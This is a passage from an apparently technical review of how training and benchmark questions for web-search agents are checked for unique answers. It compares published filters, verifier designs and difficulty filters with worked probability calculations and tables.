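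Filtering out easy questions may raise the share of training questions that have rival answers. Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues remove questions that the model answers correctly in all eight rollouts. This filter would probably remove an easy question with a unique answer. If the question had two equally findable answers, the chance that the model's answer would match the key all eight times would be at most 1 in 256, so the question would almost always stay.

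*REDSearcher* (2026) describes another pipeline, which builds graphs from Wikidata and linked web pages and then obfuscates the questions. According to the paper, a "non-trivial fraction" of the raw questions may be too easy, inconsistent or poorly supported on the web, or may lack a unique answer. Automatic checks, including one for alternative answers, remove many of these. University-level annotators then reviewed 500 questions, apparently from those that remained, and more than 85% passed.

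The annotators judged whether each question was logically consistent and whether the evidence supported it sufficiently. A question can meet both criteria and still have a rival answer, because evidence for the keyed answer does not show whether other entities also fit. Questions can also fail for reasons unrelated to rival answers, so the 85% is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of questions with one answer. People given 30 minutes to search solved 47% of the questions and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved about 40%, but these figures have the same problem as WebSailor's pass rates.

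Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026) write in *Marco DeepResearch* that obfuscation "often yields non-unique or incorrect answers", and they designed their pipeline to search for rival answers before accepting a question. They then reviewed 100 finished questions by hand. Fewer than 10% had a clear mismatch between question and answer, and they considered the rest valid but challenging. A mismatch most naturally means that the keyed answer doesn't fit the question. If the reviewers checked only for that, they would have counted a question with a correct key and several rivals as valid.

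None of these three papers gives the share of questions built by random walks or from web graphs that have a rival answer before filtering. The 28% from BrowseComp-ZH is the closest substitute because it comes from a uniqueness check on obfuscated questions. A program that confirms uniqueness only within its own graph seems unlikely to do better than annotators who were trying to write questions with only one answer on the web, but these papers don't test that.

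### What the figures count

The table compares the published figures by the fault each covers. The confidence intervals are approximate and reflect only the number of questions checked.

| Questions | Number checked | Fault counted | Share with the fault (95% interval) | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Zhou and colleagues) | 404 | Another answer meets every condition | 28% (24–33%) | Drafts, without the easy ones |
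| BrowseComp (Chen and colleagues) | 1,005 | Ambiguous or non-unique answer, noticed while checking evidence | 1.3% (0.7–2.2%) | Before removal |
| BrowseComp-Plus (Zhao and colleagues) | 200 | True rival | 1.5% (0.3–4.3%) | After removal |
| BrowseComp-Plus (Zhao and colleagues) | 200 | Any confirmed fault, including false clues and missing aliases | 5% (2.4–9%) | After removal |
| MuSiQue (Zhang and colleagues) | 19,938 | Supported alternative, including differences in granularity | 27.6% (27.0–28.2%) | Original training set |
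| NQ (Zhang and colleagues) | 15,000 | Same as for MuSiQue | 19.3% (18.7–20.0%) | Original training set |
| 2Wiki (Zhang and colleagues) | 15,000 | Same as for MuSiQue | 7.2% (6.8–7.6%) | Original training set |
| *REDSearcher* | 500 | Inconsistent or insufficiently supported | Under 15% (at most about 18%) | Apparently after automatic checks |
| Marco DeepResearch (Zhu and colleagues) | 100 | Clear mismatch between question and answer | Under 10% (at most about 16%) | After automatic checks |

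Only the BrowseComp-ZH figure and the count of true rivals in BrowseComp-Plus come from a search for other answers and mostly exclude other faults. The figures for the two program-written sets measure general quality, so subtracting them from 100% does not give the share of questions with only one valid answer.

Zhu and colleagues' small sample adds further uncertainty. If they found nine mismatches in 100 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 16%. Even if they had found none in 100, the true rate could still be nearly 4%. To estimate a rate of around 10% to within two percentage points, a team would need to review about 860 questions.

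Checking more questions does not correct for rival answers that reviewers miss. If 20% of questions have a rival answer and reviewers catch only half of those questions, the estimate will approach 10% however many they check. A team can measure how much its reviewers miss by including questions with known rivals, such as the one about Hodgson's books, and counting how many of those rivals they find.

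## Searching for counterexamples before a question is accepted

Before accepting a question, a team can search for a rival answer. Finding one proves that the question is underconstrained, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the answer is unique, because a rival may be missing from the database or hard to find on the web. The published checks differ mainly in how widely they search and how they treat an empty result.

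### Counting matches in a database

The most systematic search is a database query that counts every match, like the one Chenene and colleagues run on Wikidata. Wikidata queries use a language called SPARQL. For a footballer who was born in the 1980s and played for a particular club, the query could be:

```
SELECT (COUNT(DISTINCT ?x) AS ?n) WHERE {
  ?x wdt:P106 wd:[footballer] .
  ?x wdt:P54 wd:[club] .
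  ?x wdt:P569 ?born .
  FILTER(YEAR(?born) >= 1980 && YEAR(?born) < 1990)
}
```

The codes P106, P54 and P569 stand for occupation, sports team and date of birth. If the count is 1, the database contains no other match. *From Graph Retrieval to Schema Realization* (2025) gives templates for similar queries, including one that filters entities by a number and one that finds entities matching either of two descriptions.

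The web may still contain a counterexample, because the query counts an entity only if the database has a matching record for every condition. A footballer whose birth date is missing doesn't count, even if he was born in 1984. Suppose the database has each relevant fact for 80% of footballers and the gaps are independent. This query has three conditions, so it would count only 51% of the other footballers who meet them all. With eight conditions, it would count 17%. The query always counts the keyed answer, because the pipeline wrote the clues from that answer's records. Adding clues therefore brings the count closer to 1 both because fewer other entities fit the clues and because the query misses a larger share of those that do.

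Missing facts have the opposite effect on a negative clue. If the clue is "never played abroad", a player whose foreign club is missing from the database counts as a match, so the query can wrongly report that player as a rival answer.

Records can also conflict. *CounQER* (2020), a paper on a system for finding counts in databases, gives the example of Charlie Chaplin. Wikidata gave his number of children as six but listed nine, so whether he matched a clue about having six children depended on which record the query used. In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) checked a question that asks how many of Louisa May Alcott's siblings had Anna Alcott Pratt as a sibling. The stored answer was 2 because the source data listed only sisters, but another document recorded a brother who lived for two days.

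*LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger check of this kind. Its 544 test questions are built on a graph of about 7.6 million Wikipedia pages and the 265 million links between them. In 282 of the questions, the answer links to three intermediate pages and must be the only page of its type that links to all three. The question describes these intermediates without naming them, so other pages may fit the descriptions. The pipeline tests these substitutes too, but it apparently swaps in only one at a time and keeps the other two real intermediates. It could therefore miss a second valid answer, such as an album that links to both a substitute songwriter and a substitute producer.

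The other 262 questions involve up to ten entities with many links among them. For these, a program searches the whole graph for any other group of pages with the same types and links. This shows whether the answer is unique within the graph, but the search still misses a page that names a producer without linking to him. Annotators later confirmed a unique answer for 70.8% of the finished questions. For the other 29.2%, they found no alternative but could not rule one out.

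### Marco DeepResearch's attack loop

Zhu and colleagues search for rivals while they are still choosing the clues. Their pipeline picks an answer from a knowledge graph, and a model draws up a profile of it from linked documents, covering places, dates, numbers, categories and relations to other entities. Models in three roles then build the set of clues:

- The Generator writes two or three vague clues from the profile.
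- The Attacker searches for an entity that meets all the current clues but is not the keyed answer.
- The Analyzer adds clues that distinguish the keyed answer from the counterexamples, and the Attacker searches again.

The loop ends when the Attacker finds no counterexample and the question has more than a minimum number of clues. It runs for at most ten rounds.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the loop converges because each round adds at least one clue and each new clue removes at least some of the counterexamples. They conclude that the final clues provide "high-confidence answer uniqueness". Adding a clue cannot create a rival, but removing some rivals in every round may still leave others after ten rounds. If a question has 300 rivals and each round removes only three, 270 remain at the end. Zhu and colleagues don't say whether the pipeline discards a question that still has a known rival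 after round ten.

The argument also doesn't cover rivals that the Attacker cannot find. In an invented example, the keyed answer is a lighthouse, and 36 other lighthouses fit the clues at the start. The Attacker can find 24 of them, but the other 12 appear only in sources that its searches don't reach.

| Round | Clues | Rivals within reach | Rivals out of reach | What the Attacker finds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
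| 1 | Built 1850–1900, on an island, automated in the 1980s | 24 | 12 | Two lighthouses, both plain white |
| 2 | The same, plus red bands on the tower | 6 | 3 | One lighthouse, 40 metres tall |
| 3 | The same, plus a height under 20 metres | 0 | 1 | Nothing |

The loop stops after round three and accepts the question, although one other valid answer remains, a small red-banded tower in Chile that appears only in a Spanish-language list of navigation lights.

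The added clues removed 11 of the 12 rivals that the Attacker could not have found. A clue chosen to exclude a known rival also excludes unknown ones, and a more selective clue excludes more of them. But this works less well if the unknown rivals have something in common. If all 12 had belonged to a national service that paints its towers in red bands, the second round's clue would have removed none of them. Any rivals left at the end are also likely to be the kind that the Attacker is bad at finding, so its failure to find any in its last search is weak evidence that none remain.

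After the checking loop ends, the pipeline turns the clues into prose and obscures key entities to prevent leaks. A vaguer description can fit new answers, and Zhu and colleagues don't describe running the Attacker again on the final wording. A team that copies this design should add that final run.

They did test whether the loop improves the trained agent. They trained on equal numbers of graph-based questions with and without it, and compared the agents' scores on four tests:

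| Test | Without the loop (%) | With the loop (%) | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp, 200 questions | 14.2 | 13.8 | −0.4 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.5 | 26.8 | +2.3 |
| GAIA, text-only questions | 55.3 | 57.6 | +2.3 |
| xBench-DeepSearch | 67.0 | 68.3 | +1.3 |

Three of the four scores rose, but the changes are small. The drop on BrowseComp is less than one question in 200. The gain on BrowseComp-ZH is about seven questions out of 289, which could easily be chance. The paper gives the GAIA gain as 1.7, but the two GAIA scores differ by 2.3.

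The comparison also seems to cover only fine-tuning on example rollouts, because the paper uses the scores with the loop as the starting point for another fine-tuning experiment. It therefore doesn't show how much the loop would help in reinforcement learning. Counting how many questions in each set have rival answers would test the loop more directly.

### SciLENS's unanimous verifiers

A team can also ask several models whether a question has only one answer. *SciLENS* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) builds questions about scientific papers from a citation graph, then draws four verifiers at random for each question from a pool of twenty models. Each verifier runs its own searches and answers whether the keyed answer is correct and whether it is unique. The pipeline keeps the question only if all four answer yes to both.

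How well this works depends on whether the verifiers make the same mistakes. Suppose each of four verifiers misses the rival answer to an underconstrained question half the time. If their misses are independent, all four miss it with probability (1/2)⁴, so about 6% of underconstrained questions pass. Now suppose instead that half of these questions have a rival that no verifier can find, and every verifier catches the rest. Each verifier still misses half, but half of the underconstrained questions now pass, the same as with one verifier.

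Real verifiers probably fall somewhere between these cases. If each verifier misses the rival answers 90% of the time for a third of the underconstrained questions and 30% of the time for the rest, the average miss rate is again 50%. About 22% of the underconstrained questions would pass.

The share of accepted questions that are underconstrained also depends on how many drafts are underconstrained. If that is 28% of drafts, as found in BrowseComp-ZH, and every sound question passes, about 2% of accepted questions would be underconstrained with independent misses and 16% with a fully shared blind spot.

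The SciLENS pool is less varied than its size suggests. Six of its models come from Anthropic and fourteen from OpenAI, so about one draw in five consists entirely of models from one company. Models from different companies that search the same index will also all miss any paper it lacks. Drawing verifiers that use different search tools would help more with this problem than adding a fifth model.

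Requiring all four verifiers to accept a question also rejects some sound questions. If each verifier wrongly objects to 10% of them, and these errors are independent, 66% survive. A pipeline that can easily produce more questions may tolerate this loss, but requiring unanimity helps less if the verifiers tend to miss the same alternative answers.

### CMASS's standard of proof

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues adapt questions from four existing sets, including BrowseComp-Plus, to a fixed collection of 553 million documents, and they audit every question again. For each plausible alternative answer, the auditor must cite evidence that it meets the clues or that it fails a particular clue. A failed search doesn't count as evidence for either conclusion, and a question cannot pass while any candidate remains unresolved. The cited evidence shows which candidates the auditor considered and why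 it dismissed them, which a yes-or-no judgment would not.

In the lighthouse example, suppose the Attacker had found the Chilean lighthouse but no page that gave its height. An Attacker that reports only confirmed matches would leave it out, and the loop would accept the question. Under the CMASS standard, the loop could not accept the question until someone found the lighthouse's height or changed the clues.

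*FALCA* (2026) uses a similar rule for a model that tries to refute an agent's proposed answer during a search. The model can return "reject", "survive" or "uncertain". It should reject an answer if the evidence contradicts a firm clue, and return "survive" only if there is direct support for the key clues. When the proposed answer is that nothing fits, the model must search hard for a counterexample, and finding none is not enough to return "survive". A claim that a question has only one valid answer has the same form, since it means that nothing else fits.

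The search for rivals in CMASS runs as follows:

1. An auditor agent splits the question's wording into separate clues and looks for documents that support each one.
2. To find rivals, the auditor searches for documents that list entities of the right kind, for known candidates by name, and for descriptions of the category. It inspects the top 50 results of each query.
3. If the question passes, an independent hunter agent looks for more rivals and for other ways to read the question. It can request up to 50 results per query and reword its searches. It may use the live web for leads, but the evidence must come from the fixed collection.
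4. A separate verifier agent reads the cited passages in context and decides whether the hunter's findings invalidate the question.
5. One of the researchers reviews the clues, the quotations and the decision on each candidate. For three of the four sets, a new agent then checks the accepted question once more.

If the verifier confirms a problem, the team can try to repair the question once. If the verifier confirms a second problem, the team excludes the question. Every repaired question goes through the audit, the hunt and the human review again, which avoids the gap in Marco DeepResearch's loop.

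Considering other readings of a question can reveal valid answers that a literal database query would miss. One question asks for basketball players drafted into the NBA between 2015 and 2024 who were born in the first week of August and averaged more than 15 points per game "in a season". The stored answer lists three players. Sasha Vezenkov also qualifies because he averaged more than 15 points in a EuroLeague season, and the question doesn't say that the season must be in the NBA.

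Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure cannot rule out candidates that the agents never see. Doing so would mean checking all 553 million documents. Their search engine uses BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query. This may work especially poorly with obfuscated clues, because a page about a rival answer is unlikely to contain phrases such as "a respected arts institution". Searching for lists and named candidates partly compensates, since those queries don't depend on the wording of the clues.

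The standard also excludes some questions that have a unique answer, because the collection may lack the document needed to rule out another candidate. The team narrowed 92 of the 423 questions in the final release, but some of those changes dealt with missing evidence, so not all 92 necessarily had competing answers.

### Checks that confirm only the keyed answer

Some checks test only the keyed answer and don't search for others. In the "answer satisfaction check" in *LoHoSearch*, a search agent verifies that the keyed answer meets every condition in the question. This can catch a wrong key or a clue that became false during rewriting, but a question with several valid answers still passes because the keyed answer is one of them. The pipeline therefore has a separate uniqueness step, in which several agents try to solve the question and a judge examines any different answers they return.

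The same limit applies to Du and colleagues' test of whether a model can derive the keyed answer, and to Pang and colleagues' grounding checks, which confirm that the cited pages mention the hidden entities and support the clues. *REDSearcher* submits each question to a search engine and drops it if the keyed answer is missing from the snippets of the top 50 results. Passing this check shows that the web has some trace of the keyed answer, but a rival answer may appear in the same snippets. The pipeline also uses disagreement between solving attempts to detect rivals, though the paper calls this "not a formal guarantee".

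These checks are worth running first because they take little work, and if an answer doesn't fit its own question, there is no point in searching for other answers.

### When to stop and what extra clues cost

No search of the open web can prove that an answer is unique, so a team has to decide how much risk to accept. If 28% of drafts are underconstrained and each independent search finds a second valid answer for half of those, the chance that a question is underconstrained falls to 16% after one empty search, about 5% after three, and 0.6% after six.

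To provide this benefit, the searches should use different routes, such as lists, named candidates, another language or another search engine, because repeating the same search will mostly miss the same rivals. Even with different routes, the chance never falls below about 4% if a tenth of the underconstrained questions have only rivals that no available route can reach. More searching adds little once further routes stop turning up rivals on test questions known to have them.

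When the estimated number of rival answers is high, a search that finds none is weak evidence that the answer is unique. If λ, the expected number of rivals, is 5 and a search would find each rival half the time, an average of 2.5 rivals remain undiscovered after an empty search. The chance that the answer is unique is then only about 8%. The writer should add a clue to such a question instead of searching again.

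But adding clues can make the question too easy. Deng and colleagues call a subset of the clues "identifying" if it determines the answer without the others. For example, the Analyzer could rule out the other candidates by naming the ship whose wreck led to the lighthouse's construction. That clue might identify the lighthouse by itself, and an agent could then ignore the island, the dates, the red bands and the height.

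Several pipelines guard against this by testing whether each clue is necessary. In LoHoSearch questions with three intermediates, removing any one of them must leave more than one candidate, and each link must fit more than three entities. *VistaHop* (2026), which covers questions combining images with web search, removes clues one at a time and rechecks whether the answer is unique in its evidence graph. A clue is redundant if the others still identify the answer or if an agent can still find the answer without that clue.

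But redundant clues also protect against mistakes. If every clue is necessary, an error in a single record could turn an entity that fails only one clue into a rival answer. CMASS keeps clues that only confirm the answer, and about 30% of the reasoning steps in its 80 BrowseComp questions are of this kind. A redundant clue makes a question only slightly easier if the clue is broad.

The published figures don't measure how much easier these checks made the questions. Zhu and colleagues report that the same agent could answer 29.0% of their questions and 51.7% of those in open-source sets. Their questions therefore seem to have stayed hard, although faulty questions would also lower the 29.0% figure. The right comparison would be with questions from the same pipeline before the Analyzer added its clues.

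A writer choosing a new clue has to consider both the rivals already found and those still unknown. In the lighthouse example, "not painted plain white" would exclude the two lighthouses found in round one, but if most lighthouses have some color on them, it would leave most of the unknown rivals. A clue about red bands would exclude the same two and three-quarters of all the rivals, and searching for "red bands" still wouldn't lead an agent straight to the answer.

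## Checking uniqueness with repeated solving attempts

A team can also look for other valid answers by having agents solve the question several times, without telling them to find alternatives, and then checking any answers that differ from the answer key. Many pipelines already run such attempts to measure difficulty, so the only extra work is checking those answers.

The pass rate alone does not show whether a question has more than one valid answer. Suppose two of eight attempts at a question about a lighthouse return the keyed answer, a pass rate of 25%. Two others give no answer, and the remaining four name four different lighthouses that each fail a clue. This question is hard, but nothing suggests that it has a second valid answer. If those four attempts had all named the same lighthouse, and it met every clue, the question would be underconstrained, even though the pass rate would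 still be 25%.

Agents often give different answers to a hard question that has only one valid answer, so disagreement between attempts isn't evidence of a second valid answer either. When GPT-5-mini answered 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions four times each, Zhao and colleagues found that the most common answer was right 49.5% of the time, no better than a single attempt. In *DeepDive*, Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested their own agent on 266 BrowseComp questions. A single attempt gave the keyed answer 12.0% of the time, but at least one of eight attempts gave it for 37.6% of the questions. It is therefore normal for only one of several attempts at a hard question to give the keyed answer and the rest to be wrong, and someone has to check whether the other answers fit the clues.

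Asking a model directly whether an answer is unique avoids repeated solving attempts. In *MTA-Agent* (2026), which describes how to train agents that search with images as well as text, GPT-5.1 checks each candidate question against five criteria, including uniqueness. The prompt contains the question, the answer and the source text, but no competing answers, so GPT-5.1 can flag a question as having more than one answer only if it produces a competing answer itself.

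### REDSearcher's five filters

*REDSearcher* runs its cheapest checks first:

1. A language model tries to answer without tools. If it gives the keyed answer, the pipeline drops the question as too easy.
2. The pipeline looks for the keyed answer in search-result snippets.
3. A model compares the question with the database facts and web passages behind it, and the pipeline drops questions with clear contradictions.
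4. A strong agent with search tools makes several independent attempts. The pipeline keeps the question if at least one attempt gives the keyed answer, and records the pass rate.
5. The pipeline examines the results of those attempts and drops the question if the agent has plausibly found another valid answer.

Only the fifth filter checks for other valid answers, and it can find only those that the attempts have proposed. Suppose the agent returns the keyed answer in 20% of its attempts, a second valid answer in another 20%, and fails in the other 60%. With four attempts, the keyed answer appears at least once 59% of the time, but both answers appear only 31% of the time. Nearly half of such questions that pass the fourth filter therefore reach the fifth without the second answer having appeared in any attempt. With eight attempts, this share falls to 18%. Since a single agent makes all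 the attempts, adding more won't reveal a valid answer that this agent never finds.

*REDSearcher* adds a separate verifier agent for its reinforcement learning questions because automatically written questions often had several valid answers or inconsistent answer keys, which interfere with the reward. The verifier runs its own searches and compares what it finds with the question's stored details and a solving attempt. According to a human evaluation, it cut the error rate to 10% of its original level.

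That is a large reduction, but *REDSearcher* doesn't give the original rate. If 30% of the questions were faulty at first, 3% would still be faulty. The figure also combines wrong answer keys with rival answers, and wrong keys are easier to confirm because the reviewer has a specific answer to check. Any rival answers that both the verifier and the human reviewers missed would be missing from both the original rate and the reduced one.

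### Why one correct attempt proves little

The fourth filter shows that an agent can reach the keyed answer from the web. This is useful evidence that the key is correct, but weak evidence that it is the only valid answer. If a question has three valid answers that are equally easy to find, and every attempt returns one of them, the chance that at least one of four attempts matches the key is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or 80%. With two valid answers, it is 94%.

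The rule removes many questions that have a lot of valid answers besides the key. If a question has fifty valid answers that are equally easy to find, the chance that at least one of four attempts matches the key is only about 8%. The faulty questions that remain mostly have just a few valid answers, which makes them harder to recognise as faulty.

*SearchArt* (2026), from a team at Huawei Cloud, uses a similar rule in two stages. A baseline agent with search tools attempts each question several times, and the pipeline prioritizes questions it solves in at most half of its attempts. A stronger agent then tries these questions, and the pipeline keeps those it solves at least once. *SearchArt* acknowledges that an unsolved question may be too hard, have a wrong answer key or lack a unique answer, but it treats one success by the stronger agent as evidence that the question and answer match.

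The first stage favours underconstrained questions. If a question has three equally findable answers, the agent's answers would match the key in at most two of four attempts 89% of the time. For a sound question that the agent solves in 90% of its attempts, this would happen only 5% of the time. The second stage then accepts 80% of the questions with three answers, if the stronger agent also finds all three equally easily.

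*SearchArt* applies a stricter rule to a separate group of questions written in the style of ordinary users, dropping any question that gets inconsistent answers across repeated attempts. If a question had three answers that were equally easy to find, four attempts would all agree less than 4% of the time, so the rule would catch nearly every such question. It would also reject most hard questions with a unique answer. An agent that is right half the time and otherwise gives varying wrong answers would give the same answer in all four attempts only about 6% of the time. The rule works best for questions that agents usually answer correctly.

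### FineVerify's clue-by-clue check

Zhao and colleagues designed FineVerify to choose the best of several proposed answers, then used it for their audit of BrowseComp-Plus. It works as follows:

1. A model splits the question into separate checks, about 13 for an average BrowseComp-Plus question.
2. An agent proposes an answer.
3. The model searches for evidence on each check and marks it as supported, contradicted or not found.
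4. The answer's score is the share of its checks that are supported. The method normally stops at the first answer with a perfect score. If there is none, it returns the answer with the highest score.

The team turned off the early stop for the audit because the method would otherwise have accepted the first valid answer without checking a second one.

This method revealed the extra teams in the e-sports question about Teddy, where the team in the answer key and two others all had perfect scores. Most of the question's clues describe a competition, a record-breaking game and the players in it, so checking them gives the same result whichever team the agent proposes. Only the final condition, that Teddy was previously on the team, tests the answer itself. A writer could notice this weakness before any searching by splitting the question into checks and counting how many depend on the answer.

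The same records can expose a false clue. One question about an article on an animated film says that the article's author once received the AIA Henry Adams Medal. FineVerify found no evidence that the author and the medallist were the same person, and the researchers confirmed that two different people shared the name.

Human reviewers agreed with 114 of 118 individual judgments by GPT-5-mini and 142 of 148 by Gemini-3-flash. For five correct answers, GPT-5-mini marked 55 of 58 checks as supported, and the reviewers thought the other three were supported too. At that rate, if errors were independent, a valid answer would get a perfect score on 13 checks only about half the time, and two valid answers would both do so about a quarter of the time. The method verifies each answer once and reuses the result, so an audit that looks only for perfect scores could miss many other valid answers.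 It should also examine answers with one or two checks marked "not found" and none contradicted.

Errors in the other direction can make wrong answers look like other valid answers. Gemini-3-flash marked 67 of 83 checks on five incorrect answers as supported. The reviewers disagreed with four of those 67, so it wrongly accepted four of the 20 checks that lacked support. At that rate, an answer that fails only one clue might get a perfect score one time in five. These rates come from very few answers, but they are a good reason for a person to read the evidence before declaring a question underconstrained.

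Live web pages cause further mistakes. One question depends on which OECD countries had the most mammography machines per person in 2023. The relevant page shows 2022 figures until the visitor changes the year, which doesn't change the page's address. The verifier couldn't see the 2023 figures, so it marked a check as "not found" for Finland, the correct answer. FineVerify scores both "not found" and "contradicted" as zero. This is reasonable for choosing an answer, but an auditor should distinguish them, because a contradiction casts doubt on the answer key, while missing evidence may only reflect the browsing tool's limits.

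Checking every answer this way costs far more than writing the questions. With GPT-5-mini, four attempts and their verification cost about $0.44 per BrowseComp-Plus question, even with the early stop. At that price, checking 50,000 questions would cost $22,000, nearly 40 times what Xia and colleagues reported paying to write that many.

### EvoBrowseComp's agreement rule

A uniqueness check can also compare wrong answers with each other, without checking any clues. In *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present 800 English and Chinese questions built from recent web pages. To remove questions with several valid answers, they have six models attempt each question three times. They discard the question if more than 80% of the 18 solutions give the same answer and it differs from the key.

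More than 80% of 18 means at least 15. If a question has two equally findable valid answers and every attempt independently returns one of them, the chance that 15 or more return the rival is about 0.4%. The rule becomes useful only when one answer dominates:

| Share of attempts expected to return the same non-key answer | Chance that the rule discards the question |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.4% |
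| 70% | 16% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% |

An answer that dominates this strongly could be another valid answer that is much easier to find than the keyed one, or the only valid answer to a question with a wrong key. The rule rightly discards the question in both cases. But it also discards a sound question if most models give the same wrong answer, since nobody checks whether that answer meets the clues.

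Attempts by the same model are unlikely to be fully independent. In the extreme case, each model gives the same answer all three times, so the 18 solutions include only six independent ones. For the rule to catch a question with two equally findable answers, at least five of the six models would then have to choose the rival answer. That happens 11% of the time if each model is equally likely to choose either answer, so the rule would still miss most of these questions.

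It also depends on the models finding a valid answer most of the time. In Wang and colleagues' tests on the finished English questions, the six models' accuracy ranged from 16.5% to 42.0% and averaged about 30%. If a wrongly keyed question is equally hard, and every successful attempt returns the same true answer, only five or six of the 18 solutions would be expected to agree, far short of 15. The rule can therefore detect a wrong key only on questions much easier than most in the benchmark.

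Their human review doesn't fill this gap, because reviewers checked a sample of 400 questions only against the evidence collected for each one.

The team could find more rival answers by using a lower threshold to select answers for checking, rather than to discard questions. If a question has two valid answers, and each attempt has a 15% chance of returning the key and a 15% chance of returning the rival, the rival would appear at least twice in 18 attempts 78% of the time. Checking every non-key answer that appears at least twice would catch most of these questions, while the 80% rule would catch almost none.

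### How difficulty filters concentrate underconstrained questions

Difficulty filters such as WebSailor's, which drops questions solved in all eight rollouts, tend to keep underconstrained questions. How much this raises the share of underconstrained questions depends on the filter and the agent.

Lu and colleagues use a particularly strict filter on questions they build from knowledge graphs. A model such as GPT-4o, with basic search tools, attempts each question four times. If any attempt gives the reference answer, they discard the question.

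Keeping only the questions for which an agent misses the answer key in all four attempts can raise the share that have more than one valid answer. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 drafts, 150 have three equally findable valid answers, only one of which is in the key, and the agent always finds one of the three. It misses the key in all four attempts with probability (2/3)⁴, so about 30 of these questions remain. The other 850 have one valid answer, which the agent finds half the time, so each remains with probability (1/2)⁴, leaving about 53. The share of questions with multiple valid answers rises from 15% to 36%.

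The result depends on how difficult each kind of question is. If the agent found the answer to a sound question only 10% of the time, but still always found a valid answer to an underconstrained one, the underconstrained share would fall to 5%. It is probably more realistic to assume that both kinds are equally hard, meaning that each attempt has the same chance of finding a valid answer to either. The next table assumes this, and again starts with 15% of drafts having three answers that are equally likely to be found.

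| Chance that an attempt finds a valid answer | Sound questions that survive | Underconstrained questions that survive | Underconstrained share of survivors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 66% | 87% | 19% |
| 30% | 24% | 66% | 33% |
| 50% | 6% | 48% | 58% |
| 70% | 1% | 35% | 88% |

The effect grows with the ability of the agent that does the filtering, because a stronger agent solves nearly all the sound questions, so those it fails are increasingly the faulty ones. Lu and colleagues list a score of only 1.9% on BrowseComp for GPT-4o with browsing. If their own questions were that hard for it, the filter would have discarded few questions of either kind, and the underconstrained share would have risen only from 15% to about 16%. But they consider their questions considerably easier than BrowseComp's, so the effect may have been larger.

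These figures are calculated rather than measured. Lu and colleagues don't report how many of the surviving questions are ambiguous, and the descriptions of the filters in *REDSearcher*, *EvoBrowseComp* and *SearchArt* don't compare the share of ambiguous questions before and after filtering. A team could measure the change by drawing random samples from before and after the filter and searching equally hard for rival answers in both. About 65 questions in each sample would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the ambiguous share from 15% to 36%. If the search found only half of the ambiguous questions, each sample would need about 155 questions for the same chance.

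Removing the hardest questions as well as the easiest can still leave questions with more than one valid answer. For reinforcement learning, *REDSearcher* drops questions that are too easy or too hard, because the policy learns little from either. A question with two or three equally findable answers can have a pass rate of a half or a third, which is in the middle of the range that the filter keeps.

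For a second question set, Lu and colleagues measured difficulty in a way that avoids much of this effect. Annotators wrote questions with the help of OpenAI's o3, then had o3 try to answer them. They discarded a question if o3's answer was wrong or if there were several plausible answers, and judged difficulty by how long o3 took. A question could therefore count as hard even though the model solved it. This produced 2,997 English and 275 Chinese questions. However, the team filtered for difficulty again before reinforcement learning, which could have raised the share of questions with other valid answers that the annotators had missed.

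It is better to check uniqueness after filtering for difficulty than before. Suppose a uniqueness check first reduces the underconstrained share of the 1,000 drafts from 15% to 3%. If the four-attempt filter comes next, under the same assumptions as in the first calculation, the share rises to about 9% among the questions that pass. Checking uniqueness after the filter also takes much less work, because only 83 of the original 1,000 questions remain.

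### Telling the faults apart

A sound but hard question, a wrongly keyed one and an underconstrained one can all have the same low pass rate. To separate them, a team can compare the answers that agents return and check how well each one fits the clues:

1. **Collect answers from several different models.** Each model should make more than one attempt, and the process should continue after an attempt matches the key. Twelve attempts have a 72% chance of turning up a rival that agents return one time in ten.
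2. **Merge answers that mean the same thing.** *VeriEvol* (2026), a pipeline for mathematics problems with images, puts answers into a standard form before comparing them, so that a percentage and the equivalent decimal count as one answer. For browsing questions, this step should merge aliases and set aside answers that differ only in granularity.
3. **Check the key and every other answer against the same list of clues.** The verifier should look for evidence against each answer as well as for it. It should not know which answer is the key, since that could bias its judgment.
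4. **Compare the results with the patterns below.** A person should read the evidence before changing a key or discarding a question as underconstrained.

| Answers that the attempts return | Result of checking the clues | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The key occasionally, plus scattered other answers | Only the key meets every clue | Hard but sound |
| One other answer repeatedly, the key rarely or never | The other answer meets every clue and the key fails one | Wrong key |
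| One other answer repeatedly, the key rarely or never | Both meet every clue | Underconstrained, with a rival that is easier to find |
| One other answer repeatedly, the key rarely or never | The key meets every clue and the other answer fails one | Sound, with a tempting wrong answer |
| The key and several other answers | The key and at least one other answer meet every clue | Underconstrained |
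| Many different answers, the key rarely or never | Several answers meet every clue | Underconstrained, probably with many rivals |
| Scattered answers or none | No answer has full support, including the key | Undecided |

The second, third and fourth rows begin with the same pattern of answers, so a rule based only on agreement cannot separate them. Checking both the key and the answer most agents give against the clues can show which case applies.

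For undecided cases, a team can try a stronger agent or have a person look for the missing evidence. If neither settles it, the team should leave the question out. *VeriEvol* similarly revises an answer when the verifier has enough evidence against it, keeps the answer when the verifier's objection is inconsistent or unsupported, and rejects the problem when neither the solver nor the verifier is reliable. A browsing pipeline needs one more outcome, for questions where the verifier confirms the agent's answer and the key is also correct.

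## What a policy learns when only one valid answer is rewarded

Some questions with more than one valid answer pass every check and end up in the training data. If a rollout on such a question ends in a valid answer other than the rewarded one, fine-tuning excludes that rollout, while reinforcement learning makes the policy less likely to repeat it.

### Fine-tuning on rollouts that match the key

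Li and colleagues fine-tuned WebSailor on just over 2,000 rollouts from stronger models. Each rollout had to match the answer key, fit within 32,000 tokens and use more than five tool calls. Suppose a question has three equally findable valid answers, but the key lists only one. If the stronger model finds a valid answer 60% of the time, only 20% of its rollouts match the key. The filter discards the 40% that reach the other two valid answers along with the 40% that fail.

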